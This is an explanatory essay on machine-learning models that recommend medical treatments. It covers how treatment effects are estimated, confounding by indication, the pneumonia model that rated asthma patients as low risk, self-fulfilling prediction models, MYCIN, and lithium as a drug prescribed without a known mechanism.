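# Machine learning that recommends treatments it cannot explain

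## From naming the disease to choosing the treatment

Medical machine learning uses computer programs that learn from the records, scans and tissue samples of past patients to make predictions about new ones. Most of these programs perform classification, which means they assign a patient to a category that people have defined, such as a diagnosis or a tumour grade. A smaller and newer group predicts that one treatment will work better than another for patients of a certain kind. Often nobody can explain these predictions. Many of the models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Sometimes the biology behind the recommendation is also unknown.

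Whether a doctor should act on a recommendation that the model cannot explain depends partly on how well anyone can check it, and a treatment recommendation is much harder to check than a diagnosis.

### Checking a diagnosis

Most research on medical machine learning has aimed at diagnosis, as Challen, Denny and colleagues observed in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), and has used programs that learn from labelled examples. To build a program that detects skin cancer, for example, researchers collect photographs of skin lesions and label each one malignant or benign based on a biopsy. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The researchers can then test it without knowing how it works, by running it on photographs they kept aside and counting the cancers it misses and the harmless moles it flags.

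The labels are sometimes poor. Experts disagree about what counts as pneumonia on an X-ray, for instance, and a program that learns from their labels inherits the disagreement. Programs also fail when the setting changes. Challen and colleagues mention one that read eye scans from one make of scanner well but read those from another badly. But the developers could discover that fault because patients scanned on the second machine also had diagnoses to compare with the program's readings.

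The same paper described an expected shift from classifying patients to recommending what to do for them, for example by identifying those who would benefit most from a specific treatment. Judging such a system by how its patients fare is less simple than it sounds.

### What a treatment effect is

Predicting a patient's outcome is different from predicting how a treatment would change it, even when both predictions use the same data. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with diabetes. An ordinary risk model estimates how likely a person is to develop the disease, but a doctor considering a preventive drug needs to know how much the drug would change that likelihood. This change is the treatment effect, the difference between a patient's outcome with a treatment and the outcome without it or with another treatment.

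Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a patient would have with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome the same patient would have without it. The treatment's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody ever observes both outcomes. If a patient takes a drug and survives, the record contains Y(1), but Y(0) remains unknown. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. More data does not remove it, because each additional patient is also missing one outcome.

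Researchers therefore estimate an average over similar patients. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) gives the standard definition of this quantity, the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for what doctors know about a patient before treatment, such as age, blood results or a scan, and x is one set of those values. E means the expected value, or average, and the upright bar means "among patients for whom". So τ(x) is the average difference the treatment makes among patients whose characteristics are x. If Y is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, τ(x) is a difference in the risk of death, and a negative value means the drug saves lives.

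Papers often call τ(x) an "individualised" effect, which can mislead because it is still an average over patients with the same x. Two such patients receive the same estimate even if the drug would cure one of them and do nothing for the other.

Researchers can check a diagnosis made from a skin photograph against a biopsy result, but *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) notes that real data across the whole field contain no label for directly checking a predicted treatment effect. Instead, researchers can sort patients by predicted effect, group those with similar predictions, and compare treated with untreated patients within each group.

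The crudest version of this check puts all patients in one group. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (2026) describes a model trained on hospital records and then applied to patients in MR CLEAN, a randomised stroke trial. The model predicted that treatment would raise patients' chance of a good outcome by 10.8 percentage points on average. The trial measured a rise of 13.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 21.9). The two figures are reasonably close, but they would have been just as close if the model had predicted 10.8 for every patient. The comparison therefore gives little reason to trust the predicted differences between patients, which a doctor would use to choose a treatment.

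Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) applied stricter checks in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*. They trained 17 methods to predict who would benefit from aspirin after a stroke, using two large randomised trials with about 40,000 patients in total. They then tested the predictions on patients left out of the training data, some from the same trial and some from the other. None of the methods performed reliably in every test. Differences in benefit that appeared in the training data did not reappear in the test data, even when both came from the same trial. Aspirin may be a hard case, since its benefit in these trials was small (roughly 13 fewer patients dead or dependent per 1,000) and may have varied little between patients. The methods still produced confident-looking individual estimates, which suggested that aspirin helped some patients and harmed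 others.

### High risk and high benefit

A prognostic marker is a measurement that tells how a patient is likely to fare, whatever the treatment. A treatment-predictive marker tells who gains more from a given treatment. Medical papers usually call the latter a "predictive biomarker", an unlucky name, because both kinds predict something. An invented example separates them. Suppose that a blood test divides patients into group H and group L, and that a trial gives these death rates:

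| Group | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths prevented per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| L | 10% | 4% | 6 |

The blood test is prognostic, since untreated patients in group H die three times as often as those in group L. It is also treatment-predictive, since the drug helps patients in group L but not those in group H, who are in greater danger. A hospital that used a risk model to give 1,000 doses to the sickest patients would give them all to group H and prevent no deaths, whereas the same doses would prevent 60 deaths in group L.

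An accurate risk model does not reveal this. It would correctly predict a risk of 30% for one group and between 4% and 10% for the other, depending on how many patients in its records took the drug. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a 2026 review, warns of the same problem in neurology, where most available models estimate how patients fare under the care they happened to receive. The review notes that a high predicted risk does not establish that a particular therapy will help.

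Studying only the patients who took the drug is not enough either. In the invented trial, 4% of those in group L died, compared with 30% in the other group. The drug may work very well in group L, but the death rates would be the same if it did nothing and group L had a mild form of the disease. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016), an official American reference text, says that to identify a treatment-predictive marker, researchers should normally compare treatment with control both in patients who have the marker and in patients who lack it. It allows exceptions where early evidence is overwhelming, and cites vemurafenib, a melanoma drug that its developers tested only in patients with a particular mutation. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a 2026 review of bladder cancer treatment,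 criticizes a common failure to follow this rule. Researchers report that many marker-positive patients responded in a trial without a control group, although patients with a good outlook also respond more often to chemotherapy.

Prognostic markers can still help in choosing a treatment. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, people at higher risk gain more in absolute terms. Amar Kishan, a physician at UCLA, gives a simple example in *Setting the Stage*, a Urology Times video segment that introduces a deep-learning test for who benefits from hormone therapy in prostate cancer. The therapy lowers one patient's risk of distant spread from 20% to 10% and another's from 2% to 1%. Both risks are halved, but the first patient's falls by ten percentage points and the second's by only one. Given the side effects, the choice could reasonably differ between them.

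*Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction* (Cuzick, 2018) makes this argument against colleagues who want every marker to predict the effect of treatment before they will use it. Cuzick cites trials of chemotherapy for breast cancer in which women aged 50 to 69 had about the same proportional reduction in recurrence whether or not the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The reduction was, if anything, slightly smaller in women with affected nodes, but their absolute benefit was twice as large, 1.6% a year against 0.8%. Cuzick's institute has received support from companies that make prognostic tests, but the arithmetic is sound and applies wherever the proportional effect is constant. It is not constant in the invented example, so anyone who assumed it was would treat the wrong group.

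A claim that a marker shows "who benefits more" is incomplete without the scale used to measure benefit. Most statistical models work with ratios. The absolute difference usually matters more to a patient, as Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*.

### Why past records can reverse the answer

Hospitals hold records of many more patients than ever enter trials, so developers often train on those records. But doctors did not assign the treatments at random. They tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively, which links treatments to outcomes for reasons other than the treatments' effects. This distortion is called confounding by indication.

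The invented drug shows how bad it can get. Imagine 1,000 patients in each group, and doctors who, reasonably enough, give the drug to 90% of the high-risk group H and 10% of group L. Of the 1,000 patients who take it, 900 come from H, where 270 die, and 100 come from L, where 4 die. The death rate with the drug is 27.4%. Of the 1,000 who go without, 100 come from H and 900 from L, and 30 and 90 of them die, a rate of 12%. The drug seems to more than double the risk of death. In truth it harms neither group and helps one of them. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn of exactly this outcome, in which an estimated effect has the wrong sign. (A related problem led a pneumonia model to rate patients with asthma as low risk.)

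A model that has the blood test among its inputs can avoid the error by comparing treated with untreated patients inside each group, which recovers the true figures of 0 and 6 points. In general, this works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, an assumption statisticians call unconfoundedness. If the doctors had never run the blood test but had noticed that some patients looked grey and breathless, and nobody wrote that down, no method, however flexible, could adjust for it. A second assumption, overlap, is that some patients of each kind received the treatment and some did not. If every patient in group H had taken the drug, there would be no untreated patients in that group to compare them with.

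Researchers can check overlap at least partly from the data, but they can't check unconfoundedness that way, because the evidence against it would be in what the records leave out. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) therefore proposes estimating treatment effects from a large set of records and testing the estimates against a smaller randomised trial.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. If a coin toss divides the same 2,000 patients, each arm contains about 500 from H and 500 from L. There are 170 deaths in the treated arm (17%) and 200 in the other (20%), which shows the drug's real average benefit of three percentage points. The coin toss also balances, on average, things that nobody recorded, such as greyness and breathlessness. A few hundred randomised patients can therefore be better evidence about a drug than a hundred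 thousand records, though a trial of that size may be too small to show which patients account for the benefit.

### The interaction test

The three-point average conceals the fact that only group L benefits. To detect this, researchers use an interaction test, a statistical test of whether a treatment's effect differs between two groups of patients. *A Novel Approach to Assess the Predictiveness of a Continuous Biomarker* describes the usual form, a regression with three terms. For the invented trial it looks like this:

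log-odds of death = b₀ + b₁T + b₂L + b₃(T × L)

The odds of death are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. T is 1 for patients who took the drug and 0 for the others; L is 1 in group L and 0 in group H. The coefficient b₁ is the drug's effect in group H and equals zero. The coefficient b₂ is the prognostic part. It measures how much better untreated patients fare in L than in H, and equals −1.35. The coefficient b₃ is the drug's extra effect in group L and equals −0.98. The interaction test checks whether chance could easily have produced a value that far from zero.

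The test could quite often miss a real difference. Suppose the trial had only 400 patients, 100 in each of the four combinations, and they died at the rates in the table. There would be 30 deaths in each arm of group H, and 10 against 4 in group L. The test gives a p-value of about 0.15, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the difference is real. With 800 patients, the chance of detecting it is only slightly better than even. Haller and Ulm (2018), in *A simulation study on estimating biomarker–treatment interaction effects in randomized trials*, name low statistical power as a general weakness of such tests, because most trials recruit only enough patients to measure the average effect. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* describes the traditional procedure, which is to report one overall effect when the test is not significant. That is a sensible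 default for reporting, but a non-significant result is weak evidence that the drug works equally well in everybody.

Errors in the other direction come from testing too many markers. A researcher who tests 17 unrelated and worthless markers at the 0.05 threshold has a 58% chance that at least one will appear to matter. Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that used data from 162 randomised trials to predict who benefits, and the models that estimated treatment effects directly considered a median of 17 candidate markers. Most of those models used machine learning. The reviewers judged only 32% of the differences in benefit reported from them to be credible, compared with 87% for a simpler approach that first predicts each patient's risk and then compares the drug's effect at different levels of risk. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which rewarded researchers for testing few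 markers and for having prior evidence. But some findings contradict each other, whatever their scores. Two teams analysed the same trial of a blood thinner, and one found that the benefit varied between patients while the other found no sign that it did.

When a machine learning claim was credible, it was usually because the finished model had passed external validation, a test on patients from a trial or hospital that played no part in building it. Nine of the ten credible claims from direct models had passed such a test. Once the developers have fixed the model, its output is a single score, so a new trial has only one interaction to test, however many inputs the model uses. This also works for a black box, because the test needs the score and the patients' outcomes but nothing from inside the model.

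### Three meanings of "why"

When a doctor asks why a model recommends the drug for a particular patient, several answers could be appropriate. A model explanation describes which inputs led the model to its output, and how: "Because the patient's blood value is below the cut-off, which places the patient in group L." A mechanistic explanation describes the biology by which the treatment works in these patients: "Because the disease in group L depends on an enzyme that the drug blocks." A third answer gives the evidence that the drug works: "Because in a randomised trial 4% of such patients died with the drug and 10% without it."

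People who argue about unexplained recommendations often confuse knowing how a model chose a treatment, knowing whether the treatment helps, and knowing how it works in the body. Knowing one of these doesn't establish the others. A doctor may be able to read every line of a model's rule without learning whether the treatment helps. Even when a trial has established the benefit beyond reasonable doubt, researchers may still be guessing at the biology.

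Computer programs that recommend drugs are older than this debate, and the early ones could explain their recommendations in one of these senses. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules written with specialists' help. MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, chose antibiotics for severe infections. When the program requested information, a doctor could type "WHY" and it would display the rule it was trying to apply. One rule was that a patient under eight should not get tetracycline. Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The program did not contain that reason, so MYCIN could give a model explanation but not a mechanistic one. Clancey, who worked on the project, later recalled in *Notes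 on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he had understood every word of the tetracycline rule without seeing why it was correct.

Doctors are often in the same position. When Clancey and colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, many could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Medical students learned that a low glucose level in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful.

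Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital files. Eight outside specialists rated its prescriptions alongside those of nine human prescribers, without knowing that one of the ten was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. In every case where the organism that laboratories eventually identified was treatable, MYCIN's choices also covered it. These are good results, but like those usually reported for diagnostic programs, they measure agreement with experts and with a later test. The program worked from the files of past patients, so the study could not show whether anyone would have fared better on its advice.

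## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

MYCIN's rules came from specialists, but in a pneumonia project of the 1990s, researchers had programs learn from patients' records instead. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet at least two of the resulting models treated it as a sign that a patient was less likely to die. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because hospitals had given them such intensive care.

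### The project and its models

The project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, aimed to cut costs by finding pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. A model would predict each patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017) later explained in a talk that doctors would admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics, asking them to call if they felt no better. The models did not compare treatments, but doctors would have used their predictions to choose a treatment.

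*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Each record held 46 findings, including age, blood pressure, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma. The team built the models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods ranged from logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for a patient's findings, to a neural network with about 600 adjustable numbers.

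Of the roughly 30% of patients that each of the eight models rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that it would take at least 27,000 more cases to show a real difference between logistic regression and any of the others.

One of the methods produced if-then rules that a doctor could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that rates a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 as low risk. The program searched the records for combinations of findings associated with survival or death, and kept the rules that predicted best. When rules conflicted over a patient, it added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the prediction with the higher total.

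Ambrosino and colleagues also found that overall accuracy was a poor guide to safety. The most accurate set of rules rated 99% of the test patients as low risk, and 422 of those patients died. The team therefore penalized such errors 30 times as heavily as rating a survivor as high risk. The new rules rated only 35% of patients as low risk, and about 1% of these died, which was the clinicians' target. The new rules had an overall accuracy below 50%.

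### True of the records, dangerous as advice

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule-learning program had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. They attribute this to hospitals usually sending such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average.

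Suppose that of 100 asthma patients with pneumonia, 20 would die on an ordinary ward and 5 would die in intensive care. Doctors know these patients are in danger, so they send all 100 to intensive care, and 5 die. A model trained on the records estimates their risk of death at 5%, well below the average of 11%. If a hospital therefore put the next 100 on an ordinary ward, 20 would die, 15 more than in intensive care.

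For asthma patients, the records contain only Y(1), the outcome with intensive care, while a doctor considering the ward needs Y(0), the outcome without it. The model has correctly predicted how these patients do with intensive care, and the hospital has used that prediction to stop giving it to them.

The usual test on held-out records would not reveal the mistake, because the asthma patients in those records also went to intensive care and also died at a rate of 5%. The prediction would also look right at another hospital that treated asthma patients the same way. More records would not help, and neither would adding data on who received intensive care, because the example has no overlap, since every asthma patient received it. Confounding by indication arises from the same link between severity and treatment, but here the link makes a dangerous condition look safe.

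Cooper and colleagues' main set of records covered only people in hospital, so in 1997 they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption openly and noted that it would be unethical to test it by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital. The assumption is reasonable for a healthy 20-year-old, but it fails for patients whose risk is low because of the care they receive in hospital.

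*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) estimated how much money a model could save, using a second set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Following its neural network's recommendations would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, whereas doctors had sent home 280. The estimated saving was about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. But this assumed that the 132 of those 394 patients who had been in hospital would have done just as well at home.

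The 2005 study's definition of a bad outcome gives some protection against the asthma error. Along with death and severe complications, it included admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. A patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would therefore count as high risk, but one who was admitted as a precaution and recovered without complications would still look safe.

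### Why the team rejected the neural network

According to Caruana and colleagues, the team judged the neural network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. A simpler program had learned the asthma rule from the same kind of records, so the researchers inferred that the network must have learned it too. This inference is plausible, but nobody had seen the rule inside the network. The network never guided anyone's care, though the case is sometimes remembered as one in which a black box endangered patients.

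The team could think of several ways to fix the asthma error, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, so that error alone would not have ruled the network out. They worried more about similar errors they did not know about. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Because nobody could interpret the network, the team had no easy way to look for such patterns.

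The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. But its asthma term is a single number that the researchers could read, so they could find the error and correct it by changing the number from negative to positive, or to zero.

It is less clear how much accuracy the team gave up. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The fuller results in Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper suggest a smaller gap. Logistic regression scored 0.83 with half as many training cases, which suggests something went wrong in the larger run. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, a difference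 that chance could explain. On the larger set of hospital records, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at only about 0.02.

The asthma story is also less well documented than its fame suggests. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the inputs but don't mention the rule. The account comes from 2015, about two decades later, although Caruana had worked on the original project. It gives no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how many died there. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on the 14,199 old records.

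### A model that doctors can edit

The new model was a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which predicts risk by adding up separate contributions:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ gives the points a patient gains or loses for one finding, such as age. Logistic regression can fit only a straight line to each finding, but this model can learn a curve of any shape. The last sum covers pairs of findings that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, and a doctor can view each one as a graph.

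A fever above 41.5°C, for example, adds at least one point. One point raises a 10% risk to about 23%. The graph for asthma clearly shows that it subtracts points. An expert can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk, without changing the other terms.

The model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives on these records, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. Random forests and boosted trees both combine many decision trees and are hard to read. In this case, then, using a readable model did not reduce accuracy, though whether that holds in general is disputed.

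The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may get care sooner and more aggressively. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern, even though they had readable models too. Finding out why a model subtracts points for chest pain takes more than reading it, and Caruana and colleagues warn against treating the graphs as causal. Some details puzzled them, such as a small jump in risk at age 67 that might reflect retirement or a change of insurance.

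An expert who edits the asthma term must decide how many points to add. If nearly all asthma patients received intensive care, that number can't be estimated from the records, so the expert has to rely on medical judgement.

### Harm that leaves the model looking accurate

If a hospital had moved asthma patients out of intensive care, the model's predictions for them would soon have looked wrong, because patients it had rated low risk would have started dying. Other models can do similar harm and still look as accurate as before, or even more accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens.

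Their example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone, and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only patients with a good outlook, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital now treats the patients whom it doesn't help and withholds it from those whom it does. Some invented numbers show the effect:

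| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, of 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, of 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model's score improves when twenty more patients die within six months. It had predicted that people with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and they do even worse without treatment, so the two groups are easier to tell apart.

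Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients fares worse under the new treatment rule than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. Their proof covers a simple setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and two groups of patients. It also requires three conditions:

- Before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone or no one.
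- With the model, they treat one group and not the other, depending on whether the prediction is above a threshold.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these conditions, harm occurs when the new rule takes a treatment away from a group that it helped, or gives it to a group that it hurts. Whether a change in AUC is good news depends on past practice and on whom the new rule selects:

| Past practice | New rule | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
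|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The asthma case resembles the third row, where harm lowers the AUC, but it falls outside the proof because doctors were already treating asthma patients differently from others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that situation and models that use many measurements to future work, so a hospital can't use their table as it stands to check whether a model is safe.

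The problem also arises with ordinary treatment effects. Simulations using them produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Harm could occur even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. Some doctors already use predictions this way in small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores help them spare patients with a poor outlook the burden of treatment they expect to be futile. That can be humane, but it harms patients whom the treatment would have helped.

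Inspecting a model offers little protection against a bad treatment decision based on correct predictions. Doctors could spot the problem with the asthma rule because it contradicted what they all knew. But a rule that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner is correct and makes medical sense, so an expert would probably approve it. The mistake is deciding to treat the patients with the best outlook, and that decision is not part of the model.

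Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed rates. In the invented radiotherapy figures, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive, so it would fail this check. But a good model can fail too. If doctors give an effective preventive drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom they have no effect.

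A hospital might respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on its latest records. In the radiotherapy example, the new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would seem to confirm that treating them is futile. Challen and colleagues had warned of this loop in 2019. They described a system that predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative care. The patients' deaths reinforce the prediction when the system learns from them.

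Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead because other things change over the same period. The team recommends a cluster-randomised trial, in which doctors or other caregivers are randomly assigned to have access to the model or not, and researchers compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients.

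Cooper and colleagues had proposed much the same test for the pneumonia models in 1997, writing that high accuracy was probably necessary but not sufficient. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which some clinicians could see a model's predictions of death. Access to the predictions reduced hospital resource use without harming patients' well-being.

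## Lithium and other treatments used before they were explained

Defenders of black-box models often point out that doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, and their usual example is lithium. Psychiatrists have known since 1949 that it can calm mania, and they now give it mainly to prevent relapses in bipolar disorder, an illness of recurring mania and depression. Researchers still can't say how it works. But lithium has been tested for decades in trials on clearly described groups of patients, and many model recommendations have no comparable evidence.

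### A drug found through mistaken reasoning

In the nineteenth century many doctors blamed excess uric acid for illnesses from gout to mania and prescribed lithium because it dissolves uric acid in the laboratory. *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025) recounts that two Danish brothers, Carl and Frederik Lange, used lithium for depression in the 1880s and 1890s. When the uric acid theory lost support, psychiatrists stopped using the drug.

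John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, revived the use of lithium while testing a different theory. He believed that mania came from too much of some normal substance in the body, and that the surplus would appear in urine. He injected patients' urine into guinea pigs and concluded, wrongly, that urine from manic patients was especially poisonous. To test uric acid he needed a form that dissolves in water, so he used lithium urate, and he noticed that lithium made the animals calm. The calm was probably an early sign of lithium poisoning. Cade took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave it to ten people with mania. In 1949 he reported that all ten had improved, five of them enough to go home.

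Cade's first patient relapsed after stopping lithium, recovered when he resumed it, and died of lithium poisoning in 1950. Belmaker (2025) writes in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* that Cade abandoned the drug and forbade it in his hospital. Belmaker, a psychiatrist who has studied lithium since the 1970s, considers the discovery more a comedy of errors than rational design.

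Lithium became usable once doctors could measure its concentration in patients' blood. In Melbourne, Charles Noack and Edward Trautner did this and cut the dose when signs of poisoning appeared, and none of their 100 patients died. In Denmark, Mogens Schou published one of the first randomised trials in psychiatry in 1954, using a coin toss to assign manic patients to lithium or a placebo.

Schou and Poul Baastrup reported in 1967 that lithium also prevented relapses. Their patients had relapsed every eight months on average before taking lithium, and every 60 to 85 months while taking it. Aubrey Lewis and Michael Shepherd, two psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London, called the preventive effect a myth because the study lacked rigorous controls. Fountoulakis thinks their criticism of the methods was probably right, although later research showed that lithium does prevent relapses.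 The Danish team followed up with a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial in 1970.

### What the trials showed

*Lithium for prevention of mood episodes in bipolar disorders* (Severus, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) combined seven placebo-controlled trials with 1,580 participants. People on lithium had 0.66 times the risk of a new mood episode (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82). The effect was clearest for mania, with a risk ratio of 0.52. The ratio for depression was 0.78, with an interval that just included no effect. *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders* cites a Cochrane review in which 36% of people relapsed within a year on lithium and 61% on placebo, so lithium prevented one relapse for every four people treated.

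The evidence has weaknesses. Participants on lithium were a third more likely to leave the trials for reasons other than a mood episode, which suggests that many found it hard to tolerate. *Using the contribution matrix to evaluate complex study limitations* graded the trials by their risk of bias. The two with the lowest risk had only 238 participants together and gave a relative risk of 0.80, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.19. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether lithium works, but the trials with a higher risk of bias gave relative risks of about 0.6, so the true benefit may be somewhat smaller than the main estimate suggests.

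Psychiatrists can have this whole argument without any theory of how lithium acts on the brain.

### Seventy-five years without a mechanism

The most influential theory of how lithium works involves inositol, which cells use to relay signals. Lithium blocks an enzyme that recycles inositol, so overactive nerve cells might run short of it and become less active. Belmaker's laboratory tested this theory with ebselen, which blocks the same enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain. In 2020 the team reported that ebselen did not reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests.

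Another theory is that lithium works by inhibiting GSK-3, an enzyme that helps control metabolism, gene activity and cell death. Lithium inhibits the enzyme in the laboratory at about 2.1 millimoles per litre, but doctors generally aim for 0.6 to 0.8 in the blood. Belmaker therefore questions whether this effect has more to do with lithium's benefits or its toxicity.

Belmaker also points out that researchers in each era have found lithium acting on whatever system was then in fashion. In the 1970s and 1980s it was receptors, and by the late 1990s it was gene activity. Lithium is a simple ion and may affect all these systems, or researchers may have found what they were equipped to look for. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, are more hopeful because many newer findings point back to GSK-3 and the inositol system, but they too accept that the mechanism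 isn't fully understood. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions*, a review from February 2026, also treats it as an open question.

### What an unknown mechanism costs

Because nobody knows what lithium corrects, psychiatrists have no laboratory test to show who will benefit, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version. Doctors have to prescribe it and see whether it works, which takes 18 to 24 months per patient, according to Bourdon, Courtin and colleagues (2024) in *Methylomic signature of lithium response in bipolar disorder*. Patients whom lithium doesn't help may keep relapsing during that time.

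Some specialists believe that a patient's clinical profile predicts the response to lithium. *Could Lithium Be Preserved for the Stabilization of Bipolar Patients?* maintains that it does so "with remarkable accuracy". Belmaker objects that the profile, which includes full recovery between episodes and few other psychiatric problems, describes people with a good outlook, who might do equally well on other drugs. If so, specialists have mistaken a sign of a good outlook for a sign that lithium in particular will work.

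Giving a treatment to new groups of patients brings other risks. In the 1940s doctors recommended lithium chloride as a salt substitute for people with heart failure or high blood pressure. *Lithium orotate* describes widespread poisonings and several deaths, after which the US Food and Drug Administration banned the products. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, and retain more of it when a person eats little salt, so people on low-salt diets were especially vulnerable. Doctors now know this and can predict that certain diuretics will raise lithium to dangerous levels. They can do this without knowing how lithium calms mania, because the prediction depends on how the body gets rid of it.

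Researchers also tried lithium in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *Meta-analysis of pharmacogenetic interactions in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis clinical trials* found no overall benefit, but a possible benefit in patients with one variant of the UNC13A gene, who made up fewer than 20% of the total. *Role of the UNC13 family in human diseases* reports that in this analysis of 518 patients, survival in the subgroup rose from 40% to 69.7%. Because a result found by searching through failed trials may well be chance, Willemse, Roes and colleagues (2022) designed a placebo-controlled trial for that genetic group alone, described in *Lithium carbonate in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients homozygous for the C-allele*. The trial ended on 1 November 2025, according to CTIS's *Magnet Study*. If researchers had known how lithium could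 work in ALS, they might have focused on these patients from the start.

A wrong or incomplete mechanism can also mislead. Laboratory work on GSK-3 raised hopes that lithium would prevent Alzheimer's disease, but Belmaker reports that well-controlled trials have mostly been negative.

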